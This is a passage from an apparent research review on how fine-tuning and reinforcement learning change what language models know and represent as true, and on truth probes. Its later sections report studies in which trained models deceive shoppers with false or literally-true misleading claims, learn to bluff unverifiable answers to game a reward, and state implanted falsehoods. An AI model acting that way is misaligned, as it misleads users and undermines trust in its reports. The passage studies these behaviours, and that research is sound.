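Post-training data can also contain facts that the base model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, created the design that most later work follows. To establish what PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and took its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as "unknown" if no answer was correct (36% of the questions) and "highly known" if the top answer was always correct (24%). The rest fell in between.

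They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It fitted the known ones quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on new test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Further training lowered it. A linear formula described the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

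Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. If half the examples are known and half are unknown, a model that has fitted all the known examples and a tenth of the unknown ones should score 40.1%, and a model that has fitted all of both should score 36.4%.

After training on unknown facts alone, the model also became less accurate on facts it had known well. It still answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. When it was trained on highly known facts instead, its accuracy on these questions stayed above 98%. Gekhman and colleagues call the new errors hallucinations because the model gives a false answer where it previously had the right one. They concluded that models acquire facts mostly in pretraining,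 and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) shows mathematically how fine-tuning could repurpose features built during pretraining. In the paper's simplified model, fine-tuning turns the question-and-answer format into a trigger for existing features for relations such as "born in". The model can then answer questions about people who never appear in the fine-tuning data, provided the fine-tuning examples cover enough of the ways in which pretraining expressed the relation. The proof covers only a one-layer network, so it doesn't establish that an 8-billion-parameter model works this way.

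### Where the new facts go

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on open models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They also froze parts of the network to see which ones took in the new facts. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Known facts in the training data | Known facts held out of training |
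|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MLPs only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When the MLPs were frozen, the model learned the question format and kept its old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones. Training only the MLPs reproduced both the learning of new facts and the damage to old ones. This is consistent with MLPs storing facts, but it doesn't show that attention weights can't store them too. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) used a different training method and reports that attention and MLP weights absorbed almost equal amounts of new information per trainable parameter.

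In the same work, late MLP layers absorbed 113 bits per million trainable parameters, compared with 49 for early layers and 46 for middle layers. Earlier research on editing facts had located facts in the middle layers. The weight-grafting experiments suggest why both could be right. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. They then ran the base model, substituting the fine-tuned weights only while it processed certain tokens. Unlike patching, this leaves the information from earlier layers in place.

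Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer nearly restored the performance of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them only at the remaining tokens gave accuracy near zero. The new facts thus reached the output by two routes. The first adds the fact to the residual stream as the network reads the name, and the second retrieves it just before the answer. In Gemma and Llama 3, the second route depended mainly on the MLPs and the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the network. Either route was sometimes enough, so a method that finds one location for a fact may miss another.

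### Why old facts suffer

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for why learning new facts made the model less accurate on old ones. Training on unknown answers might teach the model to guess, the network might run out of capacity, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between these, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, accuracy on old facts fell by 39 percentage points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the identifiers.

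Interference explains why realistic names caused a larger loss than identifiers. Guessing or limited capacity should have done similar damage with both. Results for two intermediate kinds of name also support interference. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 points for identifiers to 10.3 for realistic names. The more similar a kind of name was to real cities in the base model's activations, the larger the loss.

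Their mathematical account treats the network as a memory that links a vector for each subject, its key $k$, to an answer. Learning that a new subject $j$ has a certain answer also changes the scores for an old subject $h$:

$$\text{change for } h = (\text{push towards the new answer}) \times \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, which is their cosine if both have length 1. Suppose "Italy" scores 3 points higher than "Greece" for Milan, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score for "Greece" by 5 points for Bergadena. With an overlap of 0.8, "Greece" also gains 4 points for Milan, which puts it above "Italy" if the score for "Italy" stays the same. With an overlap of 0.1, it gains only 0.5 points. Confidently stored facts are harder to overturn because the correct answer has a larger lead.

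The account predicts that forgetting rises with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with old ones. The similarities that Kaplan and colleagues measured don't fit this prediction if it is taken literally. The average cosine with real cities was 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for realistic names, so a million identifiers should disturb old facts about 40 times as much as 10,000 realistic names, but they did less damage. One possible reason is that all place names share a large common component, which raises every cosine without causing interference. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and use it only to predict which kinds of name do more harm.

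They also found a way to prevent most of the damage. They trained the model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy. During the rest of training, they penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. The drop on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, so how far the weights move is a poor guide to how much knowledge a model loses.

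The effect was smaller on ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on old facts fell from 82.0% in the base model to 79.5%. It rose to 85.2% with the output penalty and to 86.0% with attention-only training. The base model's weights must therefore have already contained some of the facts it failed to produce, and training made them easier to retrieve.

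### Lost facts or lost access

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has lost the old fact. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may damage recall while the fact survives. Dang, Hu and colleagues offer evidence for this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, university and subject of study of invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four types of fact, but for one type, the questions covered only people the model didn't know. Its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few unknown examples seriously harmed accuracy if the fine-tuning data contained no known facts of the same type.

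As accuracy fell, the model also paid less attention to the person's name when it began its answer. To test whether this was a cause, the team trained the model again with a penalty on changes in the attention layers' outputs. The penalty greatly reduced errors on the affected type and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the name fell further even as the answers improved, so reduced attention to names can't fully explain the errors.

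These results are compatible with the freezing experiment, in which damage required changes to the MLPs. A changed MLP alters the residual stream that later attention heads read, so it can redirect attention without any change to the attention weights. The two teams may also have measured partly different kinds of damage. Dang and colleagues usually trained for only three passes over the training data, and say that the model needs about 20 to learn most of the unknown facts.

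The best evidence that the facts remain in the model is that its accuracy can be restored. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts alone, then on known facts, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing in the same known facts at random worked less well. Training on them last also improved accuracy on types of fact they didn't cover, so the weights must still have held those facts, as in Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning. It remains uncertain whether a model that has learned a million realistic place names would recover as easily.

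## The internal representation of truth

A model that has stored where Paris is can use this fact to answer a question or to judge whether a statement in its prompt is true. When the model reads a statement, its activations at the end of the statement usually differ depending on whether the statement is true. The truth direction is the direction in the residual stream that separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones, whatever the topic. If a model has one, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about chemical elements.

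The truth direction is distinct from truthful speech, text likelihood and certainty. A model can write a claim that its own activations represent as false. It can also assign a higher probability to a popular misconception than to a true fact about an obscure village. A model can't know anything about "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", because neither place exists, but a probe trained only on true and false statements must still score the sentence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) avoids this problem by training probes with a third class, "neither", on such sentences.

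### Using the base model's truth probe after post-training

Du and colleagues tested whether a base model's truth direction still works after post-training. They used six sets of short true and false statements. For each set, they computed the direction from the other five, as a difference in means at the last token of the statement, in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 of Mistral-7B. They then applied the base model's probe to activations from the post-trained models, and also steered those models with the base model's direction. These are the results for Llama:

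| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model | Steering instruct model, own direction | Steering instruct model, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
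| Element symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base probe did better than the instruct model's own probe on three sets and worse on the other three, by less than 4 points each time. The base probe can do better because neither probe has seen the test topic, so the comparison measures which direction generalises better. Some of the gaps also amount to only a few statements. On the 164 animal statements, 2.3 points is about four statements. The base probe did about as well on the SFT version of Llama, and on Mistral's instruct model it was never more than 0.2 points behind that model's own probe. The Mistral SFT model performed at chance on these statements, so the team left it out.

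In the first row, the same base probe classifies 81% of city statements correctly in the base model and 96% in the instruct model. Post-training may have moved true and false statements further apart along this direction, or it may have shifted all of them relative to the probe's fixed threshold of 0, and accuracy can't distinguish the two. AUROC is a better measure here because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so it is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a perfectly reversed one.

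For steering, Du and colleagues added the direction to the activations of false statements in layers 8 to 12, and subtracted it for true ones. They measured the effect on false statements as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}}{1 - D_{\text{before}}}$$

where $D$ is the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"). If steering raises $D$ from −0.9 to 0.7, the effect is 1.6/1.9, or 0.84. The base direction came within 0.04 of the native one on every set, and within 0.02 in Mistral. It also worked in the base model itself, with effects of 0.61 to 0.83, so its success in the instruct model is a meaningful test of transfer.

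The instruct model's later layers therefore still respond to the base model's direction. But without a random vector as a control, it is hard to know how much of either effect is specific to truth.

### What the six sets leave out

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that negation greatly affects how well truth probes work. The study trained probes at every layer of four instruct models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The probes worked on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

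The likely reason is that the early layers contain a second direction, which tracks truth in affirmative statements and reverses in negated ones. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another is the same except that its sign flips when the statement contains "not". True affirmative statements are then at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so their difference in means points along (1, 1). The probe therefore separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly, but it can't separate negated ones, because the true ones are at (1, −1) and the false ones at (−1, 1), and both score 0.

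Poulis and colleagues report that the two directions each explain roughly a third of the truth-related variation at layer 12, the layer from which Du and colleagues took their direction for Llama. The direction that Du and colleagues found to survive post-training may therefore mix truth with a signal specific to affirmative sentences, and their six sets can't separate the two.

The six sets also test only simple facts. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in later layers for sums than for facts, and that probes often fail to carry over to harder tasks. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the information was there, but even within one model it lay along a different direction from the one for two cities.

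### The effect of the prompt

Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions from the two formats were almost at right angles in the model's early and middle layers. Rewording the question made much less difference than adding one, and the result held when both formats ended in the same token. A probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy at certain layers when the question was added.

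An instruction could also help probes generalise. A probe trained on two-step sums generalised poorly without the instruction, but with it the probe classified simple facts with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25.

This limits what agreement between a base and an instruct model can establish. The main text and appendix of Du and colleagues' paper differ on whether they computed their directions from bare statements or from statements after four labelled examples. Either way, both models received the same format, which is the right way to isolate the effect of post-training. But this measures agreement only in that format, and people use instruct models in a different one, a chat in which special formatting surrounds the user's message.

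Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a truth probe on plain text in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on new statements in the chat format. Its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B model, a probe trained on plain text transferred almost perfectly to the chat format at layer 24.

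Neither of these prompt studies compared a base model with its post-trained version, so they don't show that the two models' truth directions differ under other prompts. Testing this would require computing truth directions in both models under several formats. If a probe lost no more accuracy when both the model and the format changed at once than when only the format changed, post-training would have preserved the direction more generally than Du and colleagues could show.

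### Truth or plausibility

In most test sets, the false statements are also implausible. For example, "Cacti store water in their ears", which Du and colleagues used, is both false and very unlikely as a sentence. A probe that tracked plausibility would do well on these test sets. Likelihood alone can't explain the success of truth probes, because Marks and Tegmark's likelihood direction classified some datasets badly, but it could still contribute.

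Statements that people once believed are a harder test, because they are false but sound reasonable. Sturgeon and colleagues collected 120 of these for each of 15 historical characters, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. On the same topics, they also wrote false statements that the character would have rejected. They then trained instruct models to play the characters, and they rescaled the probe scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

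After the 70-billion-parameter Llama was fine-tuned on 300 answers in character, the character's false beliefs scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. Fine-tuning raised the score of the false beliefs by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, already more than a third of the way from false to true.

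One explanation is that the probe partly measures plausibility, since a sentence about the aether reads much like a correct sentence from a physics textbook. Another is that the model is less sure that these claims are false. The score is consistent with both, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. They trained another probe to separate the character's false beliefs from the false claims the character would reject, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. This makes it unlikely that the truth probe just detects what the character would say. It is weaker evidence against the probe measuring plausibility in general, since training can tilt a probe's direction away from features that overlap with its target.

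The same doubt applies to the transfer results. The results in Du and colleagues' table could also arise if post-training had preserved a direction that mixes truth with plausibility. A stricter test would use true and false statements to which the model assigns equal probability as text.

### How well beliefs hold up next to other beliefs

Post-training could leave the truth direction in place and still change how firmly a model holds particular beliefs. Dies and colleagues measured one aspect of this, which they call graded belief stability. It is the share of other statements that leave a belief intact when the model takes them as given:

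$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

Here $P$ is a statement that the model believes according to the probe, and $x$ ranges over the other statements in the same domain that the model doesn't disbelieve. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the team probed the model's activations on the sentence "Given x, P." The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of any statement that the probe counts as believed. If $t$ is 0.5 and $\Pr(P \mid x)$ is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 for four other statements, the stability of $P$ is 0.75. The stability score measures how other statements affect a belief, not whether the belief survives training.

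The study compared 12 base models with their instruct versions on cities, drug uses and word definitions, using only statements that both versions believed. Average stability was higher in the instruct model in 28 of the 36 comparisons. The size of the difference varied widely, and the base model's beliefs were more stable in several comparisons. The 36 comparisons come from only 12 pairs of models, so they are not independent. Each model also has its own threshold, so a lower threshold in the instruct model could raise its stability without any change in the conditional probabilities.

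Some evidence supports the measure. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with nearly equal probability but different stability, then challenged the instruct models on them three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 settings, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. The effect was weaker in base models, perhaps because they are worse at following a conversation. Overall, instruction tuning tends to make beliefs more stable by this measure, but the tendency is far from uniform.

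### When training rotates a direction

Some kinds of further training do rotate the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama on harmful data such as bad medical advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. At layer 56, the truth direction after training had a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. After more intensive character training, which combines DPO with fine-tuning on self-descriptions in character, the average cosine was 0.40. For the simpler role-play fine-tuning, the paper gives 0.97 in one place and 0.82 in another. All of this training started from an instruct model, so the results don't show how the truth direction changed when developers first turned the base model into an assistant.

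The choice between the old probe and a new one can affect the findings. After the intensive character training, both probes showed the character's false beliefs moving towards "true", but only the new probe showed modern truths that the character would have rejected moving towards "false".

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. The cosine similarity between the truth directions before and after training averaged 0.45 across layers, with a low of 0.17. Yet a new probe fitted to the trained model still had an AUROC of 1.00. Nabi concludes that reinforcement learning preserved the information but changed the direction that encodes it.

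But this direction separates maths problems from trivia questions, not true statements from false ones. The two kinds of question use such different words that a classifier using only the text reached an AUROC of 0.99, so a perfect score after training is very easy to achieve. Nabi also didn't train the second model, and other differences between the two models could have contributed to the rotation.

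The rotation is also surprisingly large. In a preliminary run, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that models trained only with reinforcement learning had barely changed. On the same prompts, their activations had cosines of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model. The corresponding figure in the final layer of Nabi's models was 0.49. Nabi's result comes from one small model, which is not enough to establish that reinforcement learning usually rotates directions this much.

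Nabi's result also doesn't show whether the old probe would still have worked. A refitted probe shows only that some direction separates the classes, a point *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes about truth probes in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Testing whether the old probe transfers requires applying it to the tuned model without refitting. Tsatsos did this in four model families, with probes for harmful requests. Instruction tuning and fine-tuning on another model's reasoning rotated the direction by 17 to 35 degrees, but the base model's probe lost at most 0.011 AUROC on the main test set.

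A probe can still work after this change because rotating the direction by an angle $\theta$ multiplies the gap between the two class averages, measured along the old direction, by $\cos\theta$. The gap keeps 82% of its size at 35 degrees, but only 45% at a cosine of 0.45 (about 63 degrees). Whether the remaining gap is enough to separate the classes depends on how widely the scores within each class are spread.

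### What "preserved" means

There is good but limited evidence that post-training preserves the truth direction. In two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the base model's direction still classifies short affirmative statements and still steers the instruct model's answers about them. This would be very unlikely if post-training had overwritten the representation. We would expect this result from an overlay, but Du and colleagues didn't look for the added control that an overlay also requires.

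Post-training could change a model's beliefs without changing its truth direction, by moving particular statements from the "false" side to the "true" side. If this happened to only a few statements, overall accuracy would barely change, so researchers would need to compare each statement's score before and after post-training to detect it.

It is also unknown whether reinforcement learning alone preserves the truth direction, since Nabi and Tsatsos both studied other properties. A good test would apply a frozen truth probe to the Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, using negated statements and more than one prompt format.

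## When the model's statements part from what it represents as true

A model can keep its truth direction and still state falsehoods, because its answers depend on how later computations use it. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the model affirms a statement whenever this coordinate plus a constant is above 0. With a constant of 0, every answer is correct. If training raises the constant to 2, the model affirms every statement, even though the coordinate has not changed.

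To detect such a gap, researchers need to estimate what the model represents as true separately from its ordinary answers. They usually call this the model's belief. The methods for estimating it can disagree. Some use the probabilities in a multiple-choice question, some use a truth probe, and some measure how often the model keeps to a claim when challenged.

### A shop assistant trained to please

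Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested models as assistants in a simulated shop. A customer asks which of three products has a certain feature, such as an OLED screen, and only the model can see the product details. The team made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no information about it. They compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model then classified what each reply claimed about the feature. These are the percentages for Llama-3-8b:

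| Product details | Before: claims yes | Before: uncertain | Before: claims no | After: claims yes | After: uncertain | After: claims no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 97.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| No information | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.8 | 84.5 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 26.3 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 25.8 |

Cramér's V summarises how strongly the claims depend on the details:

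$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of replies, $k$ is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller (3 in this case), and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from those expected if the claims did not depend on the details. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the details fully determine the claim. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The same formula gives a fall from about 0.43 to 0.21 for Llama-2-7b.

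Liang and colleagues estimated the model's belief by asking it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and taking the probability of the first token of its answer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between this probability and the claim in the reply, and it rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, more than it became confused about what was true. Their evidence is a chart showing that the trained model makes many more claims at low levels of belief. They give no figure for how much the beliefs themselves changed.

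This belief is also an output of the model. The comparison shows that training changed replies to shoppers more than it changed multiple-choice answers, which could happen simply because the training consisted of conversations with shoppers.

"Indifference to truth", as the team describes the result, is also partly a greater readiness to say yes. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, as

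$$d' = z(\text{yes when true}) - z(\text{yes when false})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For products with and without the feature, the table gives a $d'$ of 2.3 before RLHF and 1.5 after it. The threshold for saying yes moved by about 1.3 of the same units. So the model lost some sensitivity, but it also became much readier to claim a feature. Cramér's V and the Bullshit Index can't separate these effects, because a model that nearly always says yes leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

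Some of the new behaviour even requires the model to use the product details, because it has to pick out the favourable facts. Liang and colleagues found a large increase in paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The team used a language model to label these replies, and human annotators agreed with each other only weakly about such labels.

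### When reinforcement learning rewards a bluff

RLVR bases the reward on a program's check of the answer instead of a customer's satisfaction, but the program may be able to check only some answers. For example, tests can prove that code has a bug but not that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked when such a reward teaches a model to give the answer that nobody can check.

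Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments used logic puzzles. A puzzle lists some facts, rules such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and a goal such as p4. The model answers "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, $b$ for "derivable" without one, $r$ for "underivable" with a correct list, and 0 for "underivable" with an incorrect list. When the goal can't be derived, "derivable" is a bluff that always earns $b$. The honest answer, "underivable", earns $r$ only if the list is correct, which happens with probability $p$. They rewarded the bluff to imitate a reward that can't check a claim such as "this code is correct".

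Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same puzzle and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If $k$ of $n$ answers are bluffs, the expected advantages over the average are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

Training should therefore favour honesty when $pr/b > 1$ and bluffing when $pr/b < 1$. Suppose the model's lists are correct 77% of the time ($p = 0.77$) and a bluff earns $b = 0.6$. If a correct list earns $r = 0.7$, an honest attempt earns 0.54 on average, and bluffing spreads. Raising $r$ to 0.8 increases that average to 0.62, and honesty should survive.

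This comparison leaves out the puzzles whose goal can be derived. On those, "derivable" is correct, and learning to say it there also makes the model say it more often elsewhere. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

$$W_t\,(\tilde p\, r - b) > s\, W_o\, c$$

The left side is the push towards honesty from underivable puzzles, and the right side is the opposing push from derivable ones.

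$W_o$ and $W_t$ measure how undecided the model is on derivable and underivable puzzles respectively, and $\tilde p$ is its success rate weighted towards the underivable puzzles on which it is undecided. The correct verdict on a derivable puzzle earns $c$ more than the wrong one, and $s$ measures how much an update on derivable puzzles moves the verdict on underivable ones. As the model settles on verdicts for the derivable puzzles, $W_o$ shrinks towards 0, which leaves the simpler comparison. The derivation covers only small steps and replaces the interactions between individual puzzles with averages.

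The predictions held up fairly well. In seven settings, including bug finding and school mathematics (where "I don't know" was the safe answer), no run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed into the safe verdict. On the easier puzzles, runs that started just above 1 first dipped from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to at least 94%. When $pr/b$ started slightly below 1, training could still raise $p$ in time to prevent a collapse. All four runs that started at 0.95 recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. Four control runs, which received the same average reward at random instead of for correct lists, all collapsed. However, the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the other results come from a single run.

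Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether collapsed models still represented the correct verdict by fitting a probe before reinforcement learning and keeping it fixed. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already fine-tuned on the puzzles, and read its activations at the last prompt token. Each underivable puzzle differed from a derivable one in a single symbol, so the probe couldn't rely on length or the number of rules. The probe was 99% accurate in the starting model. In ten models that collapsed on the easier puzzles, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99.

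With its original cutoff, however, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, just as the collapsed models did. Underivable puzzles scored an average of −18 to −9 in models that ended up honest and 2 to 13 in collapsed ones, where derivable puzzles averaged 22 to 27. The probe still ranked underivable puzzles below derivable ones, and Bottman and Oblomkov call the collapse bluffing because the two kinds of puzzle remain distinct. But if the probe's classifications are taken as the model's beliefs, then most of its beliefs about the underivable puzzles changed along with its answers.

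The probe may also have learned which verdict the model leans towards, rather than whether the puzzle is derivable. The starting model answered almost every underivable puzzle honestly, so the correct verdict nearly always matched the one it was about to give. After a collapse, this leaning could still differ between puzzles. For example, the model might say "derivable" with 97% probability on one and 99.9% on another. In a simulation of the training, Bottman and Oblomkov treat the collapse as the same shift in leaning on every puzzle, which would preserve the ranking. If that is accurate, the model's output probabilities still separate the puzzles, and the distinction is not hidden inside the model. Comparing the probe's AUROC with that of the output probabilities would test this.

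### Training a model to state a false fact

Supervised fine-tuning can directly teach a model a false claim. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked in *Knowingly Wrong* whether this causes emergent misalignment, as training on bad medical advice can, and whether the effect depends on how much of the true fact the model retains.

The researchers chose 12 facts that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model already represented as true, such as the result of the Brexit referendum. To create training data, they prompted the model to answer 120 questions on each topic incorrectly, for example as if Remain had won, and never to acknowledge that this was false. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the answers for each topic. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. All the trained models stated their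 false claim in answers to new questions.

The team measured the surviving belief in the true fact with a truth probe:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false ones}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

A value of 2 means statements of the true fact score two standard deviations higher than statements of the implanted one, and a negative value means the implanted fact scores higher. Across the facts, surviving belief correlated with the share of misaligned answers at 0.96 on one set of unrelated questions and 0.77 on another.

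With only 12 facts, the correlation of 0.77 is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. The higher correlation of 0.96 is probably based on 11 facts, because the paper also gives that value for the same comparison without Pluto, a fact that caused more misalignment than predicted. The facts may also differ in other ways, such as how absurd it is to deny them.

A second set of training answers came from a prompt that described a coherent world in which the false fact was true. Most models trained on these answers scored the false fact above the true one, and they were less misaligned than models trained on the first set for 11 of the 12 facts. This supports the idea that a conflict between statement and representation causes the misalignment. But the second group was less misaligned even when both groups still believed the true fact to the same degree, so the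 conflict can't be the whole explanation.

The two prompts also describe different speakers. The first describes a model that deliberately answers incorrectly, and the answers may reflect that intent. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared the two sets of answers for seven facts and found that the first set pointed more strongly along a sycophancy direction for all seven. The misalignment could come from imitating a dishonest speaker, in which case the true fact's survival inside the model would be a by-product. A better test would vary how strongly the model represents the true fact while keeping the training text the same.

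The team's other main experiment makes "surviving belief" harder to interpret. They trained the model on increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. Afterwards, the model still preferred the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, but the more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe separated them from correct ones. Misalignment therefore rose as the probe's separation shrank, the opposite of the pattern across the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both patterns as internal inconsistency, but the probe results alone can't support a single rule that covers both.

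### When the representation changes too

Implanting a false fact in a model can change what the model represents as true as well as what it says. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept the facts in a tagged part of the prompt. In the original model, a readout of falsity from the activations averaged 0.534 for false facts. In one of the trained models, it averaged 0.013, almost the same as for true facts (0.010).

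The readout might have dropped because fine-tuning moved the representation where the old tool could no longer detect it, so the researchers refitted the tool on every trained model. The difference between true and false facts was still at most 0.004. They also challenged the models on 80 of the false facts. After two rebuttals, the original model still held the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% to 55% for the trained models. Both the internal measure and the behaviour indicate that the representation changed along with the statement.

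In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts by training models on synthetic documents. They found that how well a fact took hold depended more on whether the documents stated it clearly and agreed with each other than on whether they looked realistic. This fits the results for the coherent false worlds in *Knowingly Wrong*.

However, a model's persistence when challenged can't replace an internal measure. In the role-play experiments, Sturgeon and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama defended a character's false beliefs 14% of the time after simple fine-tuning and 62% after intensive character training. The version trained on harmful data defended its false claims at a similar rate, 56%, but its probe scores had moved towards "true" by 0.28, compared with 0.12 after the character training. The statements differed between the two, so the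 comparison is inexact, but a model can defend a claim persistently without a correspondingly large change in the probe's score.

### From a readable signal to a belief

A model's answers can also differ from what a probe reads in it when nobody trained the model to say anything false. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on true and false statements, with and without negation. Probes read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered questions about those statements badly. Post-training corrected the answers. The base models' answers had failed to use the information, so the models weren't withholding it in any interesting sense.

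Laubrock also moved activations between base and post-trained versions to locate the improvement. From the middle layers onwards, it came from the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. Post-training therefore mostly changed how the model used the information, but also changed somewhat how the model represented it.

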